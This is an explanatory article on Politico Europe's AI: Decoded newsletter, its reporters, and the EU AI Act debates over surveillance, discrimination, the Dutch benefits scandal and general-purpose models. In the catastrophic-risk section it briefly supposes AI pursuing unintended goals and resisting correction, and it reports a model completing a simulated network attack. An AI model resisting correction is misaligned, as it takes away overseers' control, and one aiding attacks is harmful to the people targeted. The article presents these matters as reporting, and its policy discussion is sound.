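# Politico Europe's "AI: Decoded" newsletter and AI reporting, 2021 to 2024

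## What AI: Decoded was and who wrote it

AI: Decoded was a weekly newsletter on artificial intelligence policy from Politico Europe, a Brussels news organisation that covers European Union politics. At least two reporters wrote it. Janosch Delcker was working on it by the summer of 2020, and Melissa Heikkilä took over around the start of 2021 and had left Politico by May 2022. During those years the EU was drafting and beginning to negotiate the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed the act in April 2021, and it has been in force since August 2024. AI policy was still a subject for specialists, and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022.

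The dates of the first and last issues are uncertain. The evidence comes from trade notices about journalists changing jobs, the reporters' own biographies, and two web pages where others quoted the newsletter at the time.

### Politico Europe and its readers

Politico, an American political news company, and the German publisher Axel Springer launched the European edition together in April 2015. In August 2021, while Heikkilä was covering AI, Axel Springer agreed to buy all of Politico, including the half of the European business it did not already own.

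The European company earns its money from advertising, event sponsorship and subscriptions, and in 2018 subscriptions brought in nearly half of the total. Subscribers pay for Politico Pro, a policy news service sold mainly to organisations, with separate products for technology, trade, energy, health care and other fields. In 2018 the cheapest subscription cost about €7,000 a year, and the most expensive cost a high five-digit sum. Politico says on the German Marshall Fund's *Digital Media Partnership* page that it offers Pro to organisations that "need to track policy developments in real-time", and delivers it through daily newsletters, news alerts and longer analysis. Companies and trade associations will pay that much because a change of wording in a draft law can cost them far more.

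The free newsletters reach a wider public and bring in sponsors. Brussels Playbook, the morning newsletter on EU politics, had around 100,000 subscribers in 2021. One issue in March 2018 was "presented by EPP Group", the centre-right bloc in the European Parliament, so a sponsor could come from the institutions the newsletter covered. Some newsletters had both general and paid versions. According to FIPP's *European edition of Politico launches daily newsletter*, Politico planned to send Morning Exchange, a weekday newsletter on finance, to nearly 20,000 bankers, policymakers, regulators and investors, with a Pro version to follow for paying subscribers.

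### How the EU makes a law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws such as the AI Act. It published the AI Act proposal on 21 April 2021, and *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) called the proposal "the first stage in a potentially long law-making process". The European Parliament, whose members voters elect directly, and the Council, where ministers from the national governments sit, then separately amend the proposal until each has its own version. The Council adopted its common position on the AI Act in December 2022, as the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #19* (2022) recorded, and Parliament followed in June 2023. Negotiators for the two bodies and the Commission next negotiate a single text behind closed doors, in a meeting known in Brussels as a trilogue. For the AI Act, they announced a political agreement on a Saturday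 in December 2023, as Meyer (2023) reported for *Fortune* in *A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act*. Parliament and the Council must still vote on the agreed text before it becomes law.

The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to entry into force. For most of that time, new drafts circulated among officials, members of parliament and lobbyists, and a reporter who obtained one had a story that readers of a policy newsletter would want immediately.

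### Delcker and the start of the newsletter

The plainest statement of who wrote AI: Decoded is a notice on Talking Biz News, a site that records job changes among business journalists. It said that Heikkilä had moved to the AI beat at Politico and would anchor "the weekly AI: Decoded newsletter". The newsletter was already running when Delcker had the beat, although the notice could be read as announcing a new publication.

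One piece of evidence is Global Government Forum's *Council of Europe starts work on legally-binding AI treaty* (2020), published on 22 July by a site that covers government. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, then had 47 member states, including Russia. One of its committees had met online with about 150 experts from 6 to 8 July to plan a study of whether a binding AI treaty was feasible. Jan Kleijssen, the organisation's director of information society and action against crime, had told AI: Decoded that there was "overwhelming agreement — but not yet consensus" on the need for such rules. It is just possible that the remark was added when the site updated the article on 24 September, but that was still two months before Delcker left.

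The other piece of evidence is *AI rules needed more than ever says top EU official*, in which Delcker described a speech to the European AI Forum by Margrethe Vestager, then an executive vice-president of the Commission. A Hungarian government website carries the item, credits Delcker as its author and links to an issue of AI: Decoded. The item is undated, but it places the Commission's white paper on AI "in February", so the year is 2020. The issue's web address shows that its headline began with "the AI treaty you've never heard of". The treaty is very likely the Council of Europe's, and the issue may be the one that contains Kleijssen's remark.

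It is harder to say how much older the newsletter was. Delcker joined Politico in 2015 as a political reporter and became its AI correspondent in January 2018. On his website, he describes this as the first full-time post of its kind at a major publication in the world. *Janosch Delcker*, a conference biography published by re:publica, calls him "the world's first AI correspondent", but speakers often supply such biographies themselves, so it is weak support for his claim. His website biography doesn't mention AI: Decoded. If Politico waited until it had an AI correspondent before starting an AI newsletter, which seems a fair assumption, the launch falls between January 2018 and the summer of 2020. Delcker may well have founded the newsletter, but no source confirms this.

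### Format and readership

The headline of that 2020 issue listed the treaty, "a tech industry reckoning" and "sabre rattling". Brussels Playbook had headlines in the same format. An issue of AI: Decoded evidently consisted of separate items on the week's news, and the Vestager item gives some idea of their length and style.

It takes up three short paragraphs. Delcker opens with Vestager asking whether the pandemic, which had shown the benefits of digital services, ought to make the Commission less critical of technology companies. She answered that the Commission's objectives were "more relevant than ever". He then explains that the white paper had proposed tough new rules for "high-risk" AI applications and lighter oversight for the rest. (In the eventual AI Act, a high-risk system is one whose use, such as hiring or policing, brings the strictest duties short of a ban.) The Commission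 had received around 1,200 submissions on the idea, and Vestager conceded that it was not easy to define which systems were high-risk and that she had no answer ready. This admission was the useful part for a lobbyist, because it showed that the definition on which much of the law would depend was still open to argument less than a year before the proposal.

Delcker or a colleague had got Kleijssen to talk on the record about an organisation that most Brussels reporters could ignore, and a second news outlet repeated the remark. So AI: Decoded contained some original reporting as well as summaries of public speeches, and in 2020 at least it covered more than EU law.

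There is little evidence about the newsletter's readers, and none of the notices or biographies gives a subscriber count. The link on the Hungarian site leads to the general newsletter section of politico.eu, where Brussels Playbook also appears. This suggests that AI: Decoded was free to read, though it does not rule out a Pro edition as well. The two places where it left a trace, a government website and a news service about government, fit Politico's description of an audience full of "decisionmakers in the public and private sectors". The audience was probably small. After the release of ChatGPT, Heikkilä told McInerney and Drage in *Why the Stories We Tell About AI Matter with Melissa Heikkilä*, an episode of their podcast *The Good Robot*, that only a year earlier AI had been a "super niche nerdy topic".

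### Heikkilä takes over

*Delcker to exit Politico* (Thompson, 2020) reported on 18 November 2020 that Delcker would leave at the end of the month. By February 2021 he was chief technology correspondent at Deutsche Welle, Germany's international broadcaster.

Heikkilä already worked at Politico, which had hired her from *The Economist* to cover technology starting in August, probably in 2019. Talking Biz News reported the hire without giving the year, but it highlighted her most-read stories of 2018. Before she moved to AI, she was a regulation reporter who covered digital tax, the gig economy, consumer policy, data and emerging technologies.

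The notice of her new role is also undated. It almost certainly came after the news of Delcker's departure. According to Talking Biz News, she was expected to live in London and travel to Brussels as the pandemic allowed. By 14 April 2021, Heikkilä was reporting on a leaked draft of the AI Act in *EU eyes strict rules for artificial intelligence* (2021), a week before the Commission published its proposal. The best estimate is January 2021, give or take a few weeks.

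The newsletter may have paused between its two authors. On 16 December 2020, Politico's home page, *Latest news*, had subscription boxes for Brussels Playbook, London Playbook and EU Influence, a weekly newsletter on lobbying, but not for AI: Decoded. This is weak evidence of a pause, because the page had room for only three boxes and Politico could easily have left out a small newsletter that was still being published.

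On the same home page, Politico's editors promised readers "wrangling and legal fights" over the EU's new "digital rulebook", which had just come out. The AI proposal was still four months away. Heikkilä told McInerney and Drage that her time at Politico had let her follow a piece of regulation from its beginnings, through the lobbying and speculation, to the first draft and then the negotiations. These must have been the early negotiations, inside Parliament and the Council, because she left before the Council settled its position and well before the trilogue of 2023.

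### The end of the newsletter, and Volpicelli

Heikkilä started at *MIT Technology Review* in May 2022, according to a Talking Biz News report on her later hiring by the *Financial Times* as its AI correspondent. She could therefore have written AI: Decoded until that spring. Whether anyone wrote it afterwards is unknown.

Gian Volpicelli later reported on AI for Politico Europe, but he arrived too late to take over the newsletter directly from her. Roush (2022), in *Volpicelli hired by Politico to cover tech in Europe*, announced his move from *WIRED* on 30 August 2022, at least three months after she had started elsewhere. Neither that notice nor Roush's undated notice of his next move, *Bloomberg hires Volpicelli to cover Europe tech*, mentions AI: Decoded. Global Data Innovation's short biography, *Gian Volpicelli*, describes him only as a former "tech journalist for POLITICO".

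A biography that doesn't mention the newsletter is weak evidence that its subject didn't write it. Heikkilä did write it, but MIT Technology Review's *Melissa Heikkilä* says only that she wrote "about AI policy and politics" at Politico. The hiring notices are somewhat better evidence, since Talking Biz News named the newsletter when Heikkilä got it but not when it reported that Volpicelli was joining. This isn't proof, as he could have started writing it later. On the present evidence, there is no reason to list him among its authors, and his Politico articles are best read as the work of a technology reporter at the same organisation.

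The trade notices don't show whether Politico closed AI: Decoded when Heikkilä left, closed it earlier, gave it to someone else, or merged it into another product. If it ended when she left, that was about six months before the release of ChatGPT and a year and a half before negotiators agreed on the AI Act, and Politico's coverage of both appeared elsewhere.

Politico now publishes a newsletter called Technology & AI. Jasper Bennink, who covers technology policy across Berlin and Brussels, writes for it, according to WeAreDevelopers' speaker profile *Jasper Bennink*. The newsletter covers some of the same subjects as AI: Decoded, but no source connects the two, so they should count as separate publications.

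## Discrimination and surveillance in the first AI Act debate

When Heikkilä took over the AI beat, policymakers in Brussels worried mainly about systems already in use that violated people's rights. Her story on the leaked draft of the AI Act mentioned software that scanned CVs, assessed creditworthiness, handed out social security benefits and helped judges decide cases. Michael Veale, a lecturer in digital rights at University College London, similarly said in The Verge's *The EU is considering a ban on AI for mass surveillance* that the law was aimed mostly at "lesser known vendors of business and decision tools", whose products often escaped scrutiny even by their own customers.

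Discrimination and surveillance were the harms raised most often. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, treated them as one problem in *EU's new artificial intelligence law risks enabling Orwellian surveillance states*, published the day after the Commission's proposal. She argued that developers might remove some bias from a program, but police forces and border agencies would still use it within a wider pattern of discrimination and make that pattern worse. One of her examples was iBorderCtrl, a border-control experiment that was supposed to detect lies from travellers' faces. The EU had spent over €4 million on it. If Chander is right, better data and more testing won't help much, and the worst uses have to be banned. The Commission's proposal banned a few uses and attached conditions to many more.

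### The proposal of 21 April 2021

The Commission sorted AI uses into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. Companies that broke the rules could face fines of up to 6% of their worldwide revenue, according to The Verge's *EU outlines wide-ranging AI regulation*.

The proposal banned four practices. Two were forms of manipulation likely to cause physical or psychological harm, one through subliminal techniques and the other by exploiting people's age or disability. The third was social scoring, in which public authorities rate people's trustworthiness and treat them unfairly as a result. The fourth was police use of live facial recognition and similar techniques in public places, for which the Commission allowed exceptions. Veale and his fellow legal scholar Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius expected little from the manipulation bans. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial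 Intelligence Act* they pointed out that few vendors would admit to intending to distort anyone's behaviour. They also thought the Commission's examples bordered on "the fantastical". In one, an inaudible sound in a lorry's cab pushes the driver to drive for longer than is safe.

The law dealt mainly with high-risk systems. These included AI in products that already had to meet EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices, and stand-alone software in eight areas, among them education, employment, essential services and benefits, policing, migration and the courts. The tier below covered systems subject to transparency rules. Users of a chatbot, for example, would have to be told that they were dealing with a machine. For everything else, such as spam filters, the Commission only encouraged voluntary codes of conduct.

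Software that ranks job applicants by their CVs is high-risk because employment is one of the eight areas. The company that sells it, which the law calls the provider, must manage the software's risks throughout its life, train it on relevant and representative data, document how it works, and build in logs and a way for a person to oversee it. To check whether the software marks down applicants from some ethnic group, the company may process data on ethnicity, which EU data protection law otherwise restricts. The company then assesses its own compliance, with no outside approval required, gives the software the CE mark that toys also carry, and enters it in a public EU database. The employer who buys it has far fewer duties, mainly to follow the instructions and monitor how the software performs.

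Changes to the product can make rules from other tiers apply. If the company adds a chatbot to interview applicants, the chatbot must identify itself. If the software reads emotions from video interviews, the employer must tell the applicants. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought the ban on social scoring would probably apply if a public employer used the software to score applicants' trustworthiness from their social media posts. A private employer could do the same without breaking that ban, and the two scholars saw no clear reason for the difference.

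They also doubted that the Commission's text would settle what "representative" data meant in practice. Two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, would write technical standards, and the law would presume that a provider who followed them had complied. Industry lobbies hard in such bodies, while most of the groups likely to suffer from a biased hiring program have no experience with them.

### The leak a week earlier

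Politico Pro, Politico's paid service, was the first to report on the draft AI Act. Bloomberg's *EU Poised to Set AI Rules That Would Ban Surveillance, Scoring* (2021), published on 13 April, drew on its own copy of the draft but acknowledged that Politico had reported on it earlier. The Verge credited Politico the next day. On 15 April, forty members of the European Parliament (MEPs) wrote to the Commission about the text, which they described as "leaked on Tuesday" (13 April). Their letter, *To the European Commission* (2021), cites a Politico Pro article as its source.

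The 81-page draft banned much more surveillance than the eventual proposal did. Silicon UK's *EU’s Proposed Rules For AI Usage Leaked Online* quoted the draft as prohibiting "indiscriminate surveillance of natural persons" when applied to everyone without differentiation. The ban covered tracking people in the street and online, and it applied to companies. But Science|Business' *EU considers sweeping new AI rules, with fines if companies don’t comply* (2021) reported that the draft's next paragraph let public authorities conduct such surveillance "for the purpose of safeguarding public security", with appropriate safeguards.

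The 40 MEPs wanted that exemption deleted because public security is the reason governments give for mass surveillance. They also noted that a ban on watching "all natural persons" might never apply, since no system watches everyone in the world.

The Commission's published proposal had no general ban on indiscriminate surveillance. The Verge called the leaked version "much stricter" and quoted Alexandra Geese, a German Green MEP who had signed the letter. It looked to her as if national interior ministers had stepped in and said no, which was a plausible guess. "Much stricter" is fair for companies and online tracking, but the difference was smaller for the police, because the leaked ban largely exempted them and a separate part of the draft only required authorisation for facial recognition in public. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that the leaked text dated from January, so the Commission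 had about three months to rewrite it and may have changed this part well before the leak.

### Facial recognition and the police

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily traits, for instance by connecting a city's security cameras to facial recognition software. The Commission had considered stricter rules before. A leaked draft of its 2020 white paper on AI included a moratorium on facial recognition, but the Commission removed it before publication.

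Under the 2021 proposal, national governments could let the police use live identification for three purposes: to search for particular victims of crime, including missing children; to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; and to find people suspected of crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years. A judge or an independent authority had to approve each use, and the approval could come afterwards only in an emergency.

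Supporters of these exceptions argued that the technology could help catch dangerous people and that strict conditions could prevent abuse. European Law Blog's *Pre-Market Requirements, Prior Authorisation and Lex Specialis* (2021) quoted supporters who thought it had "a lot to offer as a tool for enhancing public security", given red lines and safeguards. Slides in the Council of the EU's files described the law's bans as "deliberately narrow", to keep them proportionate and avoid hindering innovation.

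Geese thought there were "just too many exceptions". The ban also applied only to live identification, so the police could still film a protest and identify the protesters afterwards, subject only to the rules for high-risk systems. European companies could still export systems that police in the EU were banned from using. Critics also complained that the ban left out private companies, but EU data protection law narrowed this gap. Unless a national law allows the scanning, it generally requires consent from each person scanned, and a shop or stadium could hardly get consent from a crowd.

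The most serious objection is that, to search for one missing child, a city has to install cameras that can be used to search for anyone. A later government could then widen the list of permitted purposes without installing anything new. Requiring a judge's approval controls individual searches but does not address this problem.

On 18 June 2021 the EU's data protection authorities called for a general ban on any use of AI for "automated recognition of human features in publicly accessible spaces". The joint opinion came from the European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities sit, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. Because these bodies supervise such systems, their opinion was harder to dismiss than a campaign group's.

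Parliament took a similar line on policing on 6 October, when it adopted a resolution by 377 votes to 248. According to EPIC's *European Parliament Calls for Ban on Facial Recognition, Social Scoring* (2021), the resolution called for a ban on police facial recognition in public, private face databases such as Clearview AI's, predictive policing and social scoring. Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian MEP, argued that facial recognition had proved ineffective and often discriminated. More accurate software would weaken his argument but strengthen the objection about the cameras. The resolution was not binding, but the AI Act needed Parliament's agreement, and the other institutions now knew that a majority there wanted a ban. Amnesty International's *Bloc’s decision to not ban public mass surveillance in AI Act* criticised the final deal for lacking a full ban on facial recognition.

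### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Critics of the AI Act could most easily point to an example of discrimination from the Netherlands, where the tax authority pays childcare benefits. To find fraud, it used an algorithm that scored claims for risk, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority explained that this could give applicants without Dutch nationality higher scores, according to *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023).

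The Dutch tax authority's system flagged childcare benefit claims as possibly fraudulent, and the authority pursued the families. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reported that tens of thousands of parents and caregivers were falsely accused. Most had low incomes, and people from ethnic minorities suffered disproportionately. DutchNews.nl (2021), citing Amnesty's research, reported that the tax authority had not assessed the risks to human rights before using the model. The authority's secrecy made it very hard for parents to defend themselves. Officials wrongly accused parents over a decade, and the full scale emerged only after several years of investigation. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

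In March 2022, *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (Heikkilä, 2022) told the story to a European audience and added some of the consequences: families pushed into poverty by debts to the tax authority, suicides, and more than a thousand children taken into foster care. The tax authority had also kept secret blacklists for two decades, and being on one raised a family's risk score. In December 2021, the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of data on dual nationality. Politico later updated the article to include a second fine, of €3.7 million, issued in April 2022.

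Heikkilä built the article around Chermaine Leysner, a student with three small children. In 2012 the tax authority demanded that she repay her childcare allowance going back to 2008, a total of more than €100,000. The article dates the launch of the algorithmic system to 2013. On these dates, the algorithm can't have triggered the first letter, though it may have worsened her nine-year ordeal later. Heikkilä says that the reason for Leysner's treatment was unclear. Her case is a useful correction to the simple version of the story, in which an algorithm ruined thousands of lives. *Algorithmic Unfairness* stresses that the scandal involved the tax authority's whole way of working, and a law on AI could have dealt with only part of that.

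### Whether the AI Act would have prevented it

Renske Leijten, a Socialist member of the Dutch parliament who had helped uncover the scandal, told Heikkilä that the AI Act gave people more guarantees when companies used AI, but that the lesson of the scandal was different: "This was the government". Chander had made much the same complaint in 2021, that the duties for high-risk systems fell mainly on developers and much less on the public bodies that used the systems.

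The leaked draft had gone further, requiring users of high-risk systems to ensure that staff could disregard the output without fearing negative consequences, a protection that an official who doubts a fraud score needs. The proposal left such arrangements to the user's discretion.

Leijten's objection does not fit the Dutch case perfectly, however. The proposal defined a provider as anyone who develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under their own name. According to the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, the tax authority had drawn up the criteria for the risk profile itself. It would probably have counted as a provider, with all of a provider's duties, and a system that decided access to benefits would have been high-risk. Self-assessment looks like the bigger weakness, because the tax authority would have assessed its own compliance, and its secrecy had kept parents from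 learning why they were under suspicion.

The ban on social scoring might not have helped either. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found it unclear whether the ban covered the scoring of citizens in welfare systems. Commenting on the leaked version, Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, had warned that authorities could decide who was eligible for benefits without rating anyone's "trustworthiness".

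Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP who had signed the letter of April 2021, had joined Parliament's negotiating team for the act by 2022. She wanted systems to be assessed for their effect on fundamental rights, with the assessments published in the EU database, and she wanted an outright ban on predicting fraud by profiling people. Parliament was also proposing duties for the users of high-risk systems, including public bodies.

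Vestager, defending the act for the Commission, told Parliament that every government should be scared of such a scandal, and that the act would create the trust public services needed before they could use AI. Her answer explained why rules were desirable but didn't address Leijten's point about who had to follow them. Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister and another defender of the act, promised a national regulator for algorithms in both the public and private sectors, and said that a person should always review government decisions based on AI.

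Another defence is that the tax authority had already broken the law, as the two fines show, and the failure was in detection. According to the European Parliament's summary, the Commission's aims for the proposal included better enforcement of existing law on fundamental rights. Logs, documentation and a public register might have let a regulator or a journalist spot the problem years earlier. This seems the strongest answer to the critics, but it depends on the authority recording its own system honestly and on somebody checking those records.

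### Later uses of the article, and the newsletter's own coverage

People well beyond Brussels evidently used Heikkilä's article as a handy English account of the scandal. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), a research paper on auditing AI systems, cites it. Someone submitted the article's full text to Maryland's state legislature as testimony in 2025, and a database run by campaigners against child trafficking reproduces it. None of this shows that the article changed the AI Act.

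In the article's passage on Leijten's and van Sparrentak's criticisms, Heikkilä also links to an issue of AI: Decoded whose web address includes references to "AI bias", improving Twitter's algorithm, and the start of "the tech policy fight of the decade". The fight was probably the one over the AI Act, which would put the issue in the spring of 2021, but the address has no date. So the newsletter did cover bias. It very likely also covered the leak, facial recognition and the Dutch scandal, since these were central to its author's beat, but the MEPs' letter cites Politico Pro and the later works cite the article rather than the newsletter.

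## General-purpose models, catastrophic risk and international rules

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nineteen months after the Commission proposed an AI Act that sorted systems by their purpose. ChatGPT can write cover letters, rank them or compose spam, but OpenAI did not build it specifically for any of these tasks.

### Why ChatGPT did not fit

Most of the difficulty came from the underlying model. A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks and be built into many products, and thousands of companies now build on models such as OpenAI's. If a small firm built a CV-ranking tool on an OpenAI model, the 2021 proposal would have treated the firm as the provider. The firm would have been responsible for the training data, even though OpenAI had chosen it and the firm couldn't inspect it. OpenAI could inspect the data, but it would probably have had no obligations because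 it had sold a product with no high-risk purpose. Verfassungsblog's *Examining the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), an analysis on a constitutional law site, warned that risks such as discrimination could spread in this way to businesses that lacked the information, money or technology to reduce them.

In March 2023, Gian Volpicelli, by then at Politico, wrote in *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI* that European rulemakers were going "back to the drawing board". He noted that two German members of the European Parliament had used speeches drafted by ChatGPT to argue for reining in the technology.

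According to a summary in The European Conservative, a right-wing magazine, Politico also reported that in February Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the act, had suggested classifying AI that generates text without human oversight as high-risk, mainly because of disinformation. Critics, mostly from the centre-right, objected that this would cover dozens of harmless activities. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, thought it covered too little, since other general-purpose systems were risky too. Both objections were fair, because a tool with no fixed use doesn't fit well in a list of risky uses.

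Whether ChatGPT "broke" the plan is disputed. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, points out that the Future of Life Institute, where he works, and others had warned about the gap in August 2021. The Slovenian government, then chairing the Council, suggested treating general-purpose AI separately that November, and France took up the idea in 2022. By December 2022 the Council had agreed that providers of such systems should have some duties. Uuk helped shape the eventual rules, so he has a reason to present them as a successful adaptation, but the dates support him. Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024), however, write in *Comparative Global AI Regulation* that ChatGPT caught European policymakers "off-guard" and led to significant changes. Specialists had already seen the gap, but ChatGPT made politicians care about it. Volpicelli's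 headline therefore overstated the effect on the law, though it was right about the politics.

### The negotiations of 2023

The position Parliament voted for in June 2023 contained separate rules for foundation models, as most people then called general-purpose models. Politico's *Artificial intelligence and the EU's attempt to regulate it*, a podcast episode from Strasbourg, probably dates from that vote. In it, Thierry Breton, the internal market commissioner, answered the criticism that the act would harm innovation.

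Governments made the same criticism in the autumn. In November, France and Germany asked to drop the planned rules on foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators reportedly ended a meeting early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that he would have put the act's chances at "maybe 0% or 10%" as he left the room, though days later he was back to 50-50.

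On 18 November, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper asking for a code of conduct in place of binding rules. Developers would publish information about their safety tests but face no penalties at first. Under this approach, Fortune (2023) explained, the law would cover ChatGPT but not GPT-4, the model that powered it. The three governments wanted to regulate applications rather than the technology, following the logic of the Commission's own proposal. France and Germany were also protecting local start-ups, which Fortune's report on the final talks (2023) named as Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. Their position was consistent, but it would have made a small firm that built a CV tool on another company's model answer for a model it couldn't examine.

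At this stage, Politico reported the reaction inside Parliament. GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag* quoted an unnamed MEP who had told Politico, "This is a declaration of war", and repeated Politico's suggestion that the "power grab" could end progress on the act altogether. GZERO Media did not name the reporter, so this evidence doesn't establish whether Volpicelli wrote the story. Nick Reiners, an analyst at Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that the three countries could form a blocking minority in the Council and that agreement by 6 December was unlikely. The negotiators reached agreement three days after that date.

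### What the December deal required

The deal of 9 December 2023 kept the high-risk category and added separate rules for general-purpose models. Every provider of such a model must write technical documentation, give the companies that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers that release a model openly, with its weights (the numbers it learns in training), only have to meet the copyright and summary requirements.

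Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk, whether open or closed. The law defines systemic risk as a risk large enough to affect the whole EU market through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Providers of these models must also assess and reduce these risks, report serious incidents, protect the models against cyberattack, and test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave.

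The negotiators used the amount of computation in training to decide which models belong in this group. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), the law presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The Commission can also designate a model itself. Chun and colleagues report that the figure was a compromise between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶, a hundredfold difference, with Parliament and the Commission on opposite sides. Verfassungsblog put GPT-4 at around 10²⁵ and estimated in February 2024 that fewer than a handful of models would qualify.

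Providers of all the other models had to document them but had no duty to reduce discrimination, unreliable output or invasions of privacy, which was Verfassungsblog's main complaint. The firm with the CV tool would get better information under the final act but would still have to deal with any bias itself.

Nobody outside the negotiations seemed very pleased with the deal. In Meyer's round-up, a trade association whose members included Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple predicted an "exodus" of European AI companies, while the European Consumer Organisation thought the deal left virtual assistants "basically unregulated". Some observers still feared that France, Germany and Italy would block the text, until the national governments' representatives approved it on 2 February 2024.

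### The catastrophic-risk debate

The stricter duties were partly a response to concern about catastrophic risk, which had played little part in the 2021 debate. Catastrophic risk is the risk that advanced AI causes harm on a very large scale, through misuse or loss of human control. In 2023 hundreds of scientists and technology executives signed a one-sentence letter that compared "the risk of extinction from AI" to pandemics and nuclear war, as ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) reported.

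The argument for acting early applies even if disaster is unlikely. A sufficiently capable model might help someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon, or it might pursue goals its developers didn't intend and resist correction. Regulators can't detect such abilities by examining one product built on the model, so the developer has to test the model itself. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, so the release can't be reversed. On this view, governments that wait for proof of catastrophic harm will act too late to prevent it.

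Opponents made two claims. One was that talk of catastrophe took up officials' limited time when AI was already harming people through biased decisions, surveillance and the power of a few companies. A *Nature* editorial of June 2023, cited in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), was headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, later argued that fears about human survival had often overshadowed these harms and drawn effort away from enforcing existing laws. It cited Laurie Clarke's September 2023 Politico article, "How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans".

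The other claim was that large companies gained from the fear. If only licensed firms may build powerful models, those that can afford a licence face fewer competitors.

Politico's best-known article on this subject, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, came from its American newsroom. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon, who covered technology lobbying in Washington, counted more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks who were paid by Open Philanthropy. The foundation was financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It paid the fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that it had "effectively created in 2022". Critics told Bordelon that the network was steering Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict companies sooner.

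Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, relayed the details to *Fortune*'s readers. Three senators who were leading the Senate's AI work with Chuck Schumer each had a fellow, and a fellow in Richard Blumenthal's office had come directly from OpenAI. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries. Lazzaro called the influence covert, but Bordelon had found some of the placements on Horizon's own website.

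According to The New American, a partisan magazine hostile to the network, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, answered that the foundation and Horizon were separate, and that Horizon's founders had consulted for the foundation only until they could set up their own organisation. On the charge of helping big companies, Levine argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic but spare start-ups, which build less dangerous systems. The AI researcher Deborah Raji disagreed, arguing that a licensing regime would entrench the few companies able to cope with it. People in effective altruism, a movement with close ties to Open Philanthropy, complained that Politico had portrayed their concerns as science fiction without engaging with their arguments.

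Bordelon established who paid the fellows and where they worked. Such an arrangement is a legitimate worry when the funder has strong views and ties to AI companies. But the reporting doesn't show what any fellow advised, whether a bill changed as a result, or whether the risks are real.

The European negotiations are a better test of the claim about corporate interests, and they count against it. Google and Microsoft had lobbied to keep general-purpose AI out of the high-risk category, according to research by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory cited by The European Conservative. Google and Apple were also among the companies that signed a letter supporting the French, German and Italian plan. The human rights group Amnesty International (2023) attacked that plan as a concession to "a handful of tech companies". So in November 2023 Amnesty and the Future of Life Institute both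 wanted binding rules on foundation models. There is more support for the claim about attention, since the final act required developers to reduce risks only for the very largest models.

Catastrophic misuse has also become less hypothetical since Bordelon wrote, though the critics' complaint about neglected present harms still stands. In 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model from general release because it could exploit software vulnerabilities, and Parliament's internal market committee invited the company to a hearing. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* summarised an analysis by Jimmy Farrell of the policy group Pour Demain, who reported that Mythos had found thousands of vulnerabilities and completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network.

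### From Washington and Brussels to Bletchley

Politico covered AI as a diplomatic issue well before ChatGPT. The newsletter followed the Council of Europe's treaty plans in 2020, and on 2 March 2021 Politico published an article on why the US and Europe had to work together to curb China's ambitions in AI. Boston Global Forum's *Michael Dukakis Institute on Politico about Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reproduces two of the article's quotations but doesn't name its author. Marc Rotenberg, who directed an AI policy centre at that institute, said the EU and the US needed a technology policy that took account of China's "very aggressive position". Robin Kelly, a Democratic member of Congress, wanted democracies to write the rules before China did, but asked the Europeans to keep theirs "narrow and flexible".

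For two years after that, officials from the two sides worked on common definitions and measurements, and hardly anyone outside noticed. Mark Scott, Politico's chief technology correspondent, told Hendrix (2023) in *A Recap of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council Meeting* that this changed at a meeting in northern Sweden in the spring of 2023, when the Commission's Margrethe Vestager gave the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, a two-page note over lunch. The note proposed a voluntary code of conduct for generative AI, which they hoped to present to the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, that autumn. Scott thought the code would struggle to get "beyond platitudes", because the EU was writing a binding law and Congress was unlikely to pass anything.

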